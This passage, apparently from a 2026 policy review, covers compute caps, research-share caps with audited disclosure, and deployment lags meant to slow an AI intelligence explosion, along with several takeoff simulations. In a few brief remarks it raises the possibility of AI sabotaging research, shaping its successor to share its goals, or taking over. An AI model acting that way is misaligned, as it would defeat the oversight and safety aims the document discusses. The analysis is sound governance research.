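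A cap on inference might also lose strength fastest just after AI first becomes able to take over research. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Some of the early fall may come from companies charging a premium for a new ability and then removing that premium. Such a price cut wouldn't help a company that runs its own model.

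A cap that weakens as algorithms improve could still delay an intelligence explosion if the first fully automated researchers need a lot of compute. If each needs 100 times as much as in the example, the cap allows only 4,000 at the start. The number reaches 400,000 in about 22 months if the compute needed falls 13-fold a year, and in about 40 months if it falls fourfold. The cap would also slow the research that makes AI researchers more efficient, so the delay could be longer. To keep the workforce from growing after that, a government would have to lower the cap, which Aguirre expects may become necessary as algorithms improve.

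Better chips create a separate loophole. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A limit on FLOP/s would have prevented the 2.6-fold increase, but not the 1.8-fold gain in what each unit of computing power can do. A capped company could get that gain by replacing older chips with ones better at inference. It would have to replace most of its chips to keep up, since more than half of the world's computing power was new that year.

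FLOP/s is a poor measure of inference performance because a chip's inference performance can improve much more than its raw speed (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI has built an index that also counts memory and communication between chips (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). A regulator could close most of the hardware loophole by setting the cap in units of that index, though it would have to update the index as companies changed how they run their models.

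## Limits on the share of compute a company spends on capability research

A research-share cap limits the fraction of a company's compute that may go to capability research. It counts the compute used for AI researchers, their experiments and the training of new models together, so a company gains nothing by moving chips between these uses. It doesn't limit how many chips the company owns, and customers can keep using its models. Several versions appeared in the months after the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026.

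### Minimum shares for customers and published safety research

The AI Futures Project proposed one version a week after the letter, in *How to pace the US frontier*. The proposal would require each leading company to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. The rule sets minimums because a company has to do something with the chips it takes out of capability research. Serving customers earns money, and some safety research needs a lot of compute.

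A 5% limit still allows a lot of research. A company with a million H100s could use 50,000 of them for capability research. If 55% of those ran AI researchers, at four copies per chip as in the earlier example, the company would have 110,000 of them. If better software then cut the compute each copy needs to a quarter within a year, the same chips would run 440,000.

It is hard to define which work counts toward the safety minimum. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and the company knows far more about its own work than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project would therefore have auditors check whether the company published the work instead of judging whether it was safety research. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the results with all its competitors.

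But a company that has to publish everything about an experiment won't want to use its best algorithms in it, so its safety research may end up being about systems that nobody uses any more. As a compromise, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish all results and most code, with exceptions agreed in advance for things like code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions, and the auditors would make sure that any capability advances were still made public.

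The minimum share of compute for safety research would start at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it effectively went to capability research, and rise towards 25% once the rules seemed to work. Even then, the AI Futures Project assumes that safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on them directly, so the effective allowance for capability research is closer to 10% than 5%. Companies in countries without the rule could also read whatever US companies published, which is one reason to require publication only for safety research.

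A government that needed to act quickly could set the customer minimum at 100%, which amounts to a pause on training and experiments. People could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently. The AI Futures Project treats the 100% minimum as a stopgap until a government has auditors who can check a more complicated split.

### How auditors would check the shares

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out how a company could show outsiders where its compute goes. They call the system *verified compute allocation disclosure*, and it has four steps:

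1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip and who started the job. For research jobs it also records the code and data, and for inference, the model and the number of tokens. If an AI agent starts further jobs, the records link them to the agent.
2. **Classification.** The company converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and the company estimates how much compute stood idle.
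3. **Disclosure.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the shares, its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that it classed as something other than capability work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used.
4. **Audit.** An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen count any job that improves capabilities at all as capability work, even if it also makes models safer. They include generating or filtering training data, and internal inference that supports capability research. This broad definition removes much of the difficulty, described in the previous section, of separating research inference from training. It also means that a good deal of useful safety research would count against the cap.

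The blog version, posted by Larsen and Dean (2026), shows what a company's disclosure might look like before and after it moves compute out of capability research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with output the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, all other use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
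| Research that doesn't advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer compute that feeds into training counts as capability compute, so the totals subject to a cap are 66% and 20%. Customers get about 70% of the compute that this company frees, and the rest is split equally between safety and misuse checks. The proposal is stricter than this example, with a cap of 15% from January 2027. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they aren't very confident in any single detail.

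They want companies to make these disclosures in documents where a false statement has legal consequences. A company could first include them in the safety plan that California's SB 53 requires and later move them to its financial reports. This might help even before any audit, since a chief executive who is liable for a number has a reason to check it.

Some misclassification is unavoidable, because many research projects are borderline and reasonable reviewers will disagree about them. Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their system isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15% under a 15% cap might be using 21%, or 1.4 times its allowance. Under a 5% cap, the same error would more than double its research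 compute. A very tight share cap therefore needs much better auditing than a moderate one, and nobody has yet shown in practice that even a 6% error is achievable.

### A fixed share of a growing number of chips

A company that goes from spending 64% of its compute on capability research to 15% cuts its research compute more than fourfold, but that 15% grows as the company adds chips. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If a capped company's compute grew that fast, its research compute would return to its pre-cap level within about 13 months.

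The cap would still matter at that point, because without it the company would have four times as much compute for capability research. In the simple growth equation, a share cap lowers C by a constant proportion, so each doubling of software efficiency takes longer but r stays the same. The main attraction of a hardware freeze is that it eventually ends the acceleration if researchers and experiment compute are complements, because experiment compute stops growing. Under a share cap, experiment compute keeps growing, so the cap can slow the software loop but probably can't stop it unless a government also limits total chips.

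*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests a version without this weakness, which would cap a company's spending on research compute at a fixed amount, 10% of its total compute spending at the end of 2026. If chip prices stayed the same and the company's total compute doubled every six months, a 15% share cap would allow 24 times as much research compute as this fixed limit after two years.

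A share cap makes research compute more expensive to add. Under a 15% cap, a company has to acquire almost seven chips for every one it can put into capability research, and under the AI Futures Project's minimums it has to acquire 20. It also needs customers for most of the other chips. They may not be hard to find for now, since Gan reports that Anthropic says demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply.

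A government could instead require approval for each large training run and leave research unrestricted. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this would work much less well. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the company waited, and it could use all of them at once when approval came. Lifland calls the stored improvements a "software overhang". Thieves could also take them in the meantime. Limiting research compute slows the discovery of those improvements, and Lifland prefers it to other restrictions on research inputs.

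### Rules on which models may do research

Another way to limit automated research is to restrict the AI that does it. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might be limited to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, call this a *deployment lag*. They distinguish it from a *freeze*, which would bar all models above some fixed level of capability. Under a lag, unlike a freeze, the best permitted model keeps improving, but with a delay.

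A lag holds a company back only slightly when models improve slowly, but a great deal when they improve fast. If the usefulness of AI researchers doubles every year, a nine-month-old model is about 60% as useful as the newest one. If it doubles every three months, the old model is only an eighth as useful. The AI Futures Project's simulations also show that, compared with the project's minimum compute shares for customers and safety research, the nine-month rule allows faster progress at low levels of capability but slows it more at high ones.

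That timing suits the AI Futures Project's view that extra time is most useful late in an intelligence explosion, when the risks are greater and AI systems can help with safety research. A constant share cap, by contrast, gains most of its time early. An age rule would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. People who doubt that an explosion is coming have less reason to object to the rule, because on their view it would affect hardly anyone.

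In Ord's terms, the rule sets a minimum generation time for part of the loop, because a model can't help build its successor until nine months after its training ends. It doesn't limit how many copies of the old model a company may run, or how many experiments those copies may do. If experiments are the bottleneck, making the AI researchers less capable might not slow the company much. Tadepalli attributed over a third of Anthropic's recent acceleration to extra research compute, which an age rule wouldn't restrict. A research-share cap restricts both AI labor and compute for experiments, so its effect depends less on whether the two are substitutes or complements.

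An age rule is no easier to verify. Lifland points out that auditors would have to account for all of a company's compute to be sure that no newer model was doing research on some of it. They would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. So an age rule would also need the disclosure system that Dean and Larsen designed for a compute cap.

Lifland and Dean conclude that compute caps are about as good as lags or freezes, or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag or freeze has more lasting, structural benefits. They think the difference is small enough that they would support whichever was clearly easier to enact, and they say they may well change their minds. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, would rather block the internal use of new models than reallocate compute, though mostly within a system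 where risk assessments determine what a company may do.

The choice between the cap and the age rule depends partly on how close automated research is. If a company is about to reach it, a cap that constrains it in the first week is more useful than an age rule whose main effect comes a year later. The age rule is better timed if the worst risks come from much more capable models. Combining the two covers both cases but adds a second set of rules to audit.

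In *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton proposes a simpler rule, that companies may use only publicly released models for their own research. Using METR's data on Anthropic, Brinton calculates that the company's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one between late February and late September 2026, on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point on Epoch AI's index adds about 9% to research productivity. If the two scales match, losing 5 points would lower productivity by about a third. But a company could close the gap by releasing its models sooner, so the rule would probably reduce secrecy more than speed. Brinton agrees that it wouldn't be enough by itself.

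### Who gives up compute for safety research

A minimum share of compute for safety research doesn't necessarily slow capability research, because the company can take that compute from what it uses to serve customers. Gan, an economist, asks whether a regulator would reduce risk more, for a given loss of service to customers, by setting this minimum or by capping the share spent on capability research.

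Gan reuses the scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, in which a company takes 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top experts. The company spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. The chance of catastrophe during those 18 months is 75%, a figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers all later risk. About half of that knowledge would accumulate without any compute set aside for safety, and the rest depends on safety compute, with diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore makes knowledge accumulate only about a fifth faster.

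A company can take compute for safety from capability research or from customers. Taking it from capability research also slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new level of capability arrives. But the company then spends longer at each level, and something may go wrong in any month it spends there. Gan finds that, on balance, a unit of safety compute lowers risk about 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

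Delay also hurts customers, who have to wait longer for better models and for the chips that the company can release once capability research is finished. If customers could take over more than 63.5% of the company's compute after the 18 months, delay hurts them so much that the extra safety compute should come from their share. Otherwise, some of it should come from capability research.

| Share of compute customers can use afterwards | Risk reduction per unit of lost service, customers pay | Risk reduction per unit of lost service, research pays |
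|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

In the main comparison, Gan lets customers lose about two months' worth of services out of 18. Taking compute only from customers, and using more of it for safety early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that could also cut capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

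This apparent case against research-share caps depends heavily on how much of its compute a company already spends on capability research. If that share is above 64%, slowing the research becomes the cheaper option even when customers can use every chip it frees, because taking one percentage point of compute from a large share delays progress less than taking it from a small one. Dean and Larsen's example company is right at that threshold. Gan also cites Anthropic's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include more than capability research, so the accounts don't show whether Anthropic is above 64%, but the disclosures Dean and Larsen propose would.

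The better source of compute also depends on how much customers must give up. Each chip they lose is worth more to them than the last. If they had to give up about a third of their services, taking compute from capability research instead would sacrifice less value in every case.

The result also assumes that safety research is productive. Gan sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive, the extra time would no longer make up for the longer exposure to risk, and taking compute from customers would lower risk more. Someone who thinks current safety research achieves little should be wary of using Gan's model to argue for a slowdown. But they would also have little reason to trust safety research that uses compute taken from customers, and might prefer to stop until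 someone finds a better approach.

Taking the compute for safety from customers does not restrain self-improvement, because every new capability still arrives on the same date. The AI Futures Project's proposal avoids this by setting a minimum for customers as well as for safety, so the compute has to come out of capability research.

### The politics of moving compute to customers

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, sorts proposals for pacing AI development into three types. Input limits reduce the resources that go into it, safety gates require companies to meet a standard before they continue, and speed limits restrict how much progress companies may make at a time. Leicht (2026) finds in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that input limits are the most fashionable because they are easy to measure and agree to.

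These limits are easy to agree to partly because they can look like good business. Unlike most other ways of slowing AI, they can therefore appeal to people who don't want to slow it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested that the company might move compute from research to serving customers. Leicht sees a similar view in David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who is sceptical of recursive self-improvement and would rather see the compute go into products.

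Leicht objects that input limits seem fairly easy to game, the problem that verified disclosure tries to solve. Leicht would use all three types in sequence, and expects politicians to act soon whether or not anyone has a good design ready. Without a good design, they might simply order companies to give all their compute to customers. This blunt approach has some expert support, since it is also the AI Futures Project's option for a government with no time to prepare.

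The IFP would make the shift conditional. Officials would first specify which kinds of automated research could create severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company passed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff from that research to work such as serving customers and building new applications. This avoids giving up progress for a danger that may not appear, but it depends on someone noticing in time that a threshold has been passed, and a fast software feedback loop might leave only weeks to respond.

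Westover objects to another conditional approach, in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before using it. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so approval would rest on unprincipled judgements made under commercial pressure. As a stopgap, Westover would prefer a six-month age rule, a limit on research compute, or both. In August, the AI Futures Project had described direct limits on risk as the ideal system, but warned that they would take longer to prepare and that a government could misuse them. A limit on the share of compute is cruder, but it applies to every company equally and leaves less room for favouritism.

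How long a US-only share cap could last depends on China. The AI Futures Project estimates that if US companies halted, Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up, because much of their progress comes from American models and algorithms. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. By 1 December 2026, Lifland was arguing in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for a pause on AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, US companies would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

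## What simulations predict when compute is frozen or cut

Some caps freeze a company's research compute, and others cut most of it at once. Several groups have modelled a freeze, a cut or both. Their results for a freeze range from three years of progress in a single year to progress that gradually stops.

### A freeze on the day AI takes over research

Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought begins when a company hands all its research to AI, and the company's research compute stays fixed from then on. They assume that 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher, so labour rises 900-fold. After that, labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. Labour and experiment compute combine under the Cobb-Douglas rule, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks.

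| Input | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the effective limit | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 11 |

This version of r already allows for experiment compute that doesn't grow, so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

The range for the immediate speed-up comes mostly from the guesses of five AI researchers. They thought such a workforce would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average guess of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so they convert that average to a tenfold speed-up of software progress. When the same researchers judged each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. The range's middle value, 8, is lower than both estimates.

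The simulation advances one doubling of software efficiency at a time. If a doubling takes D months, the next takes D × 2^(p(1/r − 1)) months, where p describes how much extra parallel labour helps. After each doubling r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the effective limit. Davidson and Houlden ran this many times with inputs drawn from the ranges above:

| Progress, in years at the recent overall pace | Chance it fits into a year | Chance it fits into four months |
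|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 or more | about 20% | about 10% |

The simulation assumes that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months. Getting three years' worth of AI progress from software alone would take six years' worth of software progress at that rate, or 24 doublings.

In a single run with the middle values, the first doubling takes 11 days, an eighth of three months. If λ is 0.6, the middle of the range that Clark reported for teams of AI agents, and labour and compute have equal weight, p is 0.3. The pace rises for about seven doublings but peaks only 14% above its starting level, because r soon drops below 1. All 24 doublings take about a year.

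In a typical run, the software loop barely accelerates. Most of the extra progress comes from the jump on the first day, when 900 times as much labour starts work, and a freeze that begins that day is too late to prevent it. Ten years of progress in one year is much less likely, because r would have to stay high for a long time and the limit would have to be far away.

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact percentages. They do stand by the rougher conclusion that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times the recent pace and might be more than 10 times, but would not reach 30 times without a major change in how AI works.

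The simulations didn't include a cut in compute, but their equations can be used to estimate its effect. If a company loses nine tenths of its chips, labour and experiment compute both fall tenfold, and software progress slows by a factor of 10^λ, or about fourfold at λ = 0.6. The eightfold jump becomes a twofold one, and three years' worth of progress takes about four years. This probably understates the slowdown, since the company also has to train its new models on a tenth of the chips.

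### A freeze in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's own simulation starts earlier, while people still do much of the research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes it as predicting when AI reaches a series of milestones. These include the *Automated Coder*, which fully automates coding, and, later, superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best people at virtually all mental work. The period between such milestones is called *takeoff*.

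The model measures capability as effective compute, so the dates it predicts depend on how much effective compute each milestone needs. The project first inferred the amount needed for the Automated Coder from METR's time horizons. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had huge weaknesses because nobody knows which time horizon would amount to full automation. They added two alternatives, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

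In this model, ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, an estimate based on interviews and surveys of AI researchers. No amount of additional coding labour can raise research effort more than 15-fold.

With parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, favoured before the project's latest revision, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later. Freezing experiment and training compute changes this a lot, but the effect depends on the date:

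| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

A freeze lets a company keep the chips it has but stops it from getting more. It therefore has no effect on the first day, and is far more effective with three years' warning than with one.

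A rough hand calculation reproduces the fourfold slowdown before 2039. Experiment compute was growing about threefold a year and human labour about twofold, with both expected to slow by 2030. At the survey's 2.5-fold gain for each tenfold increase, compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. Without compute growth, software progress gradually falls towards 30% of its normal pace and averages about half over the period. Software normally supplies about half of all progress. The other half comes from growing training compute and disappears, so overall progress falls to about a quarter of its normal pace.

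This arithmetic leaves out automation. AI labour would add to research effort as it improved, but the more AI labour there was, the more a shortage of experiments would hold it back. In the full simulation, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

### A tenfold cut

A cut is harder to simulate than a freeze. Like other takeoff models, the standard AI Futures Model calculates a company's capability by multiplying all the training compute it has ever used by its current software efficiency. Neither of the obvious ways to represent a sudden tenfold compute cut in this formula works.

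A simulation can model a cut in compute in two ways. One is to divide past training compute by ten. This exaggerates the slowdown, because capability drops tenfold overnight, as if the company had lost the models it had already trained. The other is to leave the past total alone and let it grow more slowly. This understates the slowdown, because every new algorithm improves all the training the company did before the algorithm was invented, so capability keeps rising with software almost as though compute had not been cut.

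A 2026 analysis of compute cuts therefore modified the model so that an algorithm improves only the training that comes after it. Let E be capability, T the amount of training compute the company uses per year, and S its software efficiency:

dE/dt = T · S

Software follows the growth equation used for r, with R for research effort and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find:

(dS/dt) / S = R / S^β

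With hardware frozen, E and S end up growing at the same rate. If S is growing faster than E, each year of training adds a larger proportion to E than the last, so E's growth rate rises until it matches that of S. If S is growing more slowly than E, E's growth rate falls until the two match.

Now cut all research compute tenfold and freeze it there. The eventual slowdown, N, follows in four steps.

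1. T falls tenfold, so capability at first grows a tenth as fast. Research effort falls by a smaller factor, m. The surveys suggest an m of 2.5.
2. Software is now improving faster than capability. By the time the company reaches any given capability, it has better software than it would have had at that point without the cut.
3. Once the two growth rates match again, capability grows at 1/N of its uncut pace. That pace is T · S/E, and T is a tenth of what it was, so S must be 10/N times as large.
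4. Better software makes the next idea harder to find. This slows software progress by a factor of (10/N)^β on top of m, so N = m × (10/N)^β.

Solving for N gives:

N = (m × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

With m = 2.5 and β = 1, the slowdown N is 2.5 × 2 = 5, because the company's software is twice as good at each level of capability, which makes each further improvement twice as hard. If ideas barely get harder to find, β is close to zero and the slowdown is only about m. If they get harder to find very quickly, better software can't make up for lost training and the slowdown approaches the full tenfold.

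| β | m = 1.7 | m = 2.5 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 10 |

The first column uses another set of interviews, cited by Forethought, in which AI researchers thought their progress would be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute. Tadepalli took an exponent of 0.45 for research compute from Greenblatt, which implies an m of 2.8, close to the survey estimates, and an N of 5.3 at β = 1.

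In simulations that sampled every parameter of the modified model from the project's ranges, the median slowdown was about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. With all parameters at their medians, the slowdown ranged only from 5.2 to 6, depending on how capable AI was at the time of the cut. A cut two years before the Automated Coder produced a slowdown of about fivefold. The interval is wide mostly because the current rate of software progress is uncertain. Faster progress with the same research inputs suggests that the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly, which implies a lower β and a smaller slowdown.

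If takeoff would take two years with chips frozen, it would take about 12 years if chips were first cut tenfold and then frozen. The real slowdown might be somewhat larger, because the model treats all training as one continuous run. A company that had to restart training to use a new architecture would be slowed more by having a tenth of the chips.

The same relationship makes a pause riskier if chips keep accumulating. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the US and China pause software progress just before an intelligence explosion but continue to add compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates how fast an explosion would be if the deal broke down, using the project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute speeds one up about fivefold. By 2033, three years into the deal, compute would have grown about 100-fold, and an explosion that would have taken a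 year would take two weeks. By 2040, after another 100-fold increase, it might take a single day. The surveys covered a tenfold change, so applying their results to a 10,000-fold one is a long extrapolation, and limits on how fast a company can train a model would probably stop the speedup well before it reached one day. The two-week figure, which is still alarming, relies on less extrapolation.

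### The projected effects of share caps

A share cap cuts research compute but doesn't freeze it. Dean and Larsen expect a 15% cap starting in January 2027 to cause a year's delay. They think this is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more lasting policy in place.

Lowering the 66% in their example to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut. With m scaled to match and β = 1, the formula gives a slowdown factor of about 2.8. The AI Futures Project's median date for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything was July 2027, six months after the cap would start. Multiplying those six months by 2.8 gives 17 months, a delay of 11 months. This is only a rough check because the formula assumes frozen hardware, but it shows how much the promised year of delay depends on the forecast. The same cap would gain more time if more of the takeoff remained when it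 started.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* after METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast. All of them now expected a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. The term means an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than work without it.

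ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed one assumption in a model derived from theirs. Suppose that AI improves much more slowly at judging whether a good score reflects real value, because people can't easily check such judgements. The date for AI that outperforms top experts then moves from June 2027 to February 2029. That is 20 months from an assumption about research judgement, compared with 12 from the cap.

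#### When the time is gained

In August, the AI Futures Project simulated its stricter 5% rule, starting at the Automated Coder milestone. Most of the time the rule added came at fairly low levels of capability.

This follows from a constant proportional slowdown. If three equal steps in capability would take nine, six and three months at full speed, a cap that doubles the duration of each step adds nine months to the first but only three to the last.

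Growth in chips makes the late gains smaller still. In Gan's model, which ties research speed to the square root of research compute, a more capable AI also does research faster, up to ten times as fast by the end. The equations make it easy to combine a share cap with a freeze on the company's total compute. The table shows how long takeoff lasts if either or both begin at the Automated Coder:

| Share for capability research | Total compute doubles every six months | Total compute frozen |
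|---|---|---|
| 50% (Gan's reference case) | 18 months | 32 months |
| 15% | 25 months | 58 months |
| 5% | 33 months | 100 months |

If chips keep arriving, capping research's share at 15% slows research 1.8-fold on the first day but only about 1.2-fold by the end, because the company reaches each level later, when it has more chips. Freezing total chips while leaving half for research lengthens takeoff almost as much as cutting research's share to 5%. With both measures, takeoff takes over eight years. Share caps are easier to introduce, but relying on them alone appears to forgo much of the delay that limiting total chips could add.

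Anthropic's chief executive has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading AI model for their own research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) simulates such waits using the AI Futures Project's most recent takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The delays are limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. A 15% cap would delay superintelligence by about three times as long as the 60-day wait, if the two estimates are comparable.

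### Progress without AI labour

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a quite different picture. It forecasts METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, and assumes that only experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. Its main equation includes neither human nor AI researchers.

Under that assumption, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. Time horizons depend on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, their growth rates must be proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of time horizons.

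A freeze therefore ends exponential progress, though gradually. With β = 1 and constant experiment compute, algorithmic efficiency rises by the same amount every year. If the next doubling takes a year, the one after takes two and the third takes four. A one-off cut has a milder effect if compute then resumes its old growth, because it delays progress only by the time compute takes to recover. Compute and time horizons both doubled about every seven months in the data, so a tenfold cut would delay progress by about two years.

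The forecasts use OpenAI's spending plans, under which its compute growth slows from around 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time is then forecast for 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time is forecast seven years later than it would be on the old trend. The delays are greater for longer tasks because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slow period.

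Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share the same algorithms but used different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with compute along roughly straight lines of the same slope, as the theory requires, although they flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. This tests the link between training compute and capability, which few people dispute, but it can't show whether enough AI researchers could replace experiments.

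The paper states that its model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption and is accurate only until one begins. An appendix adds human labour and gets the same result as long as labour and compute grow at similar rates. AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips would break that condition, because their number could grow while compute stayed the same.

Anthropic's recent record also fits the model poorly. In the model, the pace of progress can double only if research compute grows twice as fast, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli argues that research compute grew instead, which could reconcile part of the record with the model, but still attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour.

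### What drives the disagreement

The table compares the four models. The last column shows how much a tenfold cut slows progress compared with a freeze alone.

| Model | Role of AI labour | Result of a freeze | Further effect of a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Grows with software efficiency | About a 60% chance of three years' progress in one | About 4 times slower (at λ = 0.6) |
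| AI Futures Model | Grows with capability, but its benefit levels off | Takeoff in 4 years instead of 1.33 (freeze from 2029) | About 6 times slower |
| Gan | Part of a research speed that rises tenfold | Takeoff in 32 months instead of 18 | About 3 times slower |
| Whitfill and colleagues | None | Growth fades towards zero | The same fading growth, from a lower level |

The two models disagree about a freeze less than they appear to, because they start it at different points. Forethought's freeze starts when AI already does all the research, whereas the AI Futures Model's starts two years before the Automated Coder arrives and so also withholds chips that would have helped build that coder. A company with the same hardware could therefore have a slow takeoff in one model and a fast year in the other.

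The main dispute is over how much AI labour speeds up software progress. If it contributes nothing, a compute freeze eventually ends rapid progress. But if 900 times as much labour makes software progress eight times as fast, a freeze on the day AI takes over the research still allows several years' worth of progress in one year.

The same assumption makes a cut more effective, because a company that loses nine tenths of its chips also loses nine tenths of its AI researchers. This loss has little effect on the sixfold estimate, because by that stage in the AI Futures Model the company has more AI labour than its experiments can use. If labour were still as valuable as in Greenblatt's formula, where the two exponents add up to 1, research effort would fall by the full factor of ten, and N would be 10 whatever the value of β. Duplicated work would lower N somewhat. So people who expect AI researchers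 to speed up progress enormously have good reason to doubt a freeze, but they should expect more from a deep cut.

The AI Futures Model may well have undervalued AI labour. Less than three months before METR's assessment, even the model's most aggressive parameters gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no strong conclusion. If the mistake was undervaluing AI labour, the long delays the model predicts from a freeze are too optimistic, and the sixfold slowdown it predicts from a cut is probably too low.

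## How algorithmic efficiency is measured, and how precisely

The rate at which algorithms improve is the largest source of uncertainty in both the sixfold slowdown and Tadepalli's calibration. A government also needs to know this rate, because it determines how soon developers could train a dangerous model under a given cap. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

The most direct measurement would compare the compute that old and new methods need to reach the same capability. But companies rarely train the same model both ways, because they stop using the old method once they have a better one. Researchers therefore have to estimate the difference from existing models or run small-scale comparisons themselves.

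### Fitting a formula to published models

One method starts with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Researchers collect those two numbers for many published models, along with each model's publication date and its score at predicting text. They add a term to the formula that makes the same size and amount of data count for more each year, and find the rate of increase that best fits the scores.

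In 2024, Epoch AI used data from hundreds of language models to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, which means it doubles about every 8 months. People still use this estimate, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only pretraining and its data end in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, which it attributes to a 2024 study.

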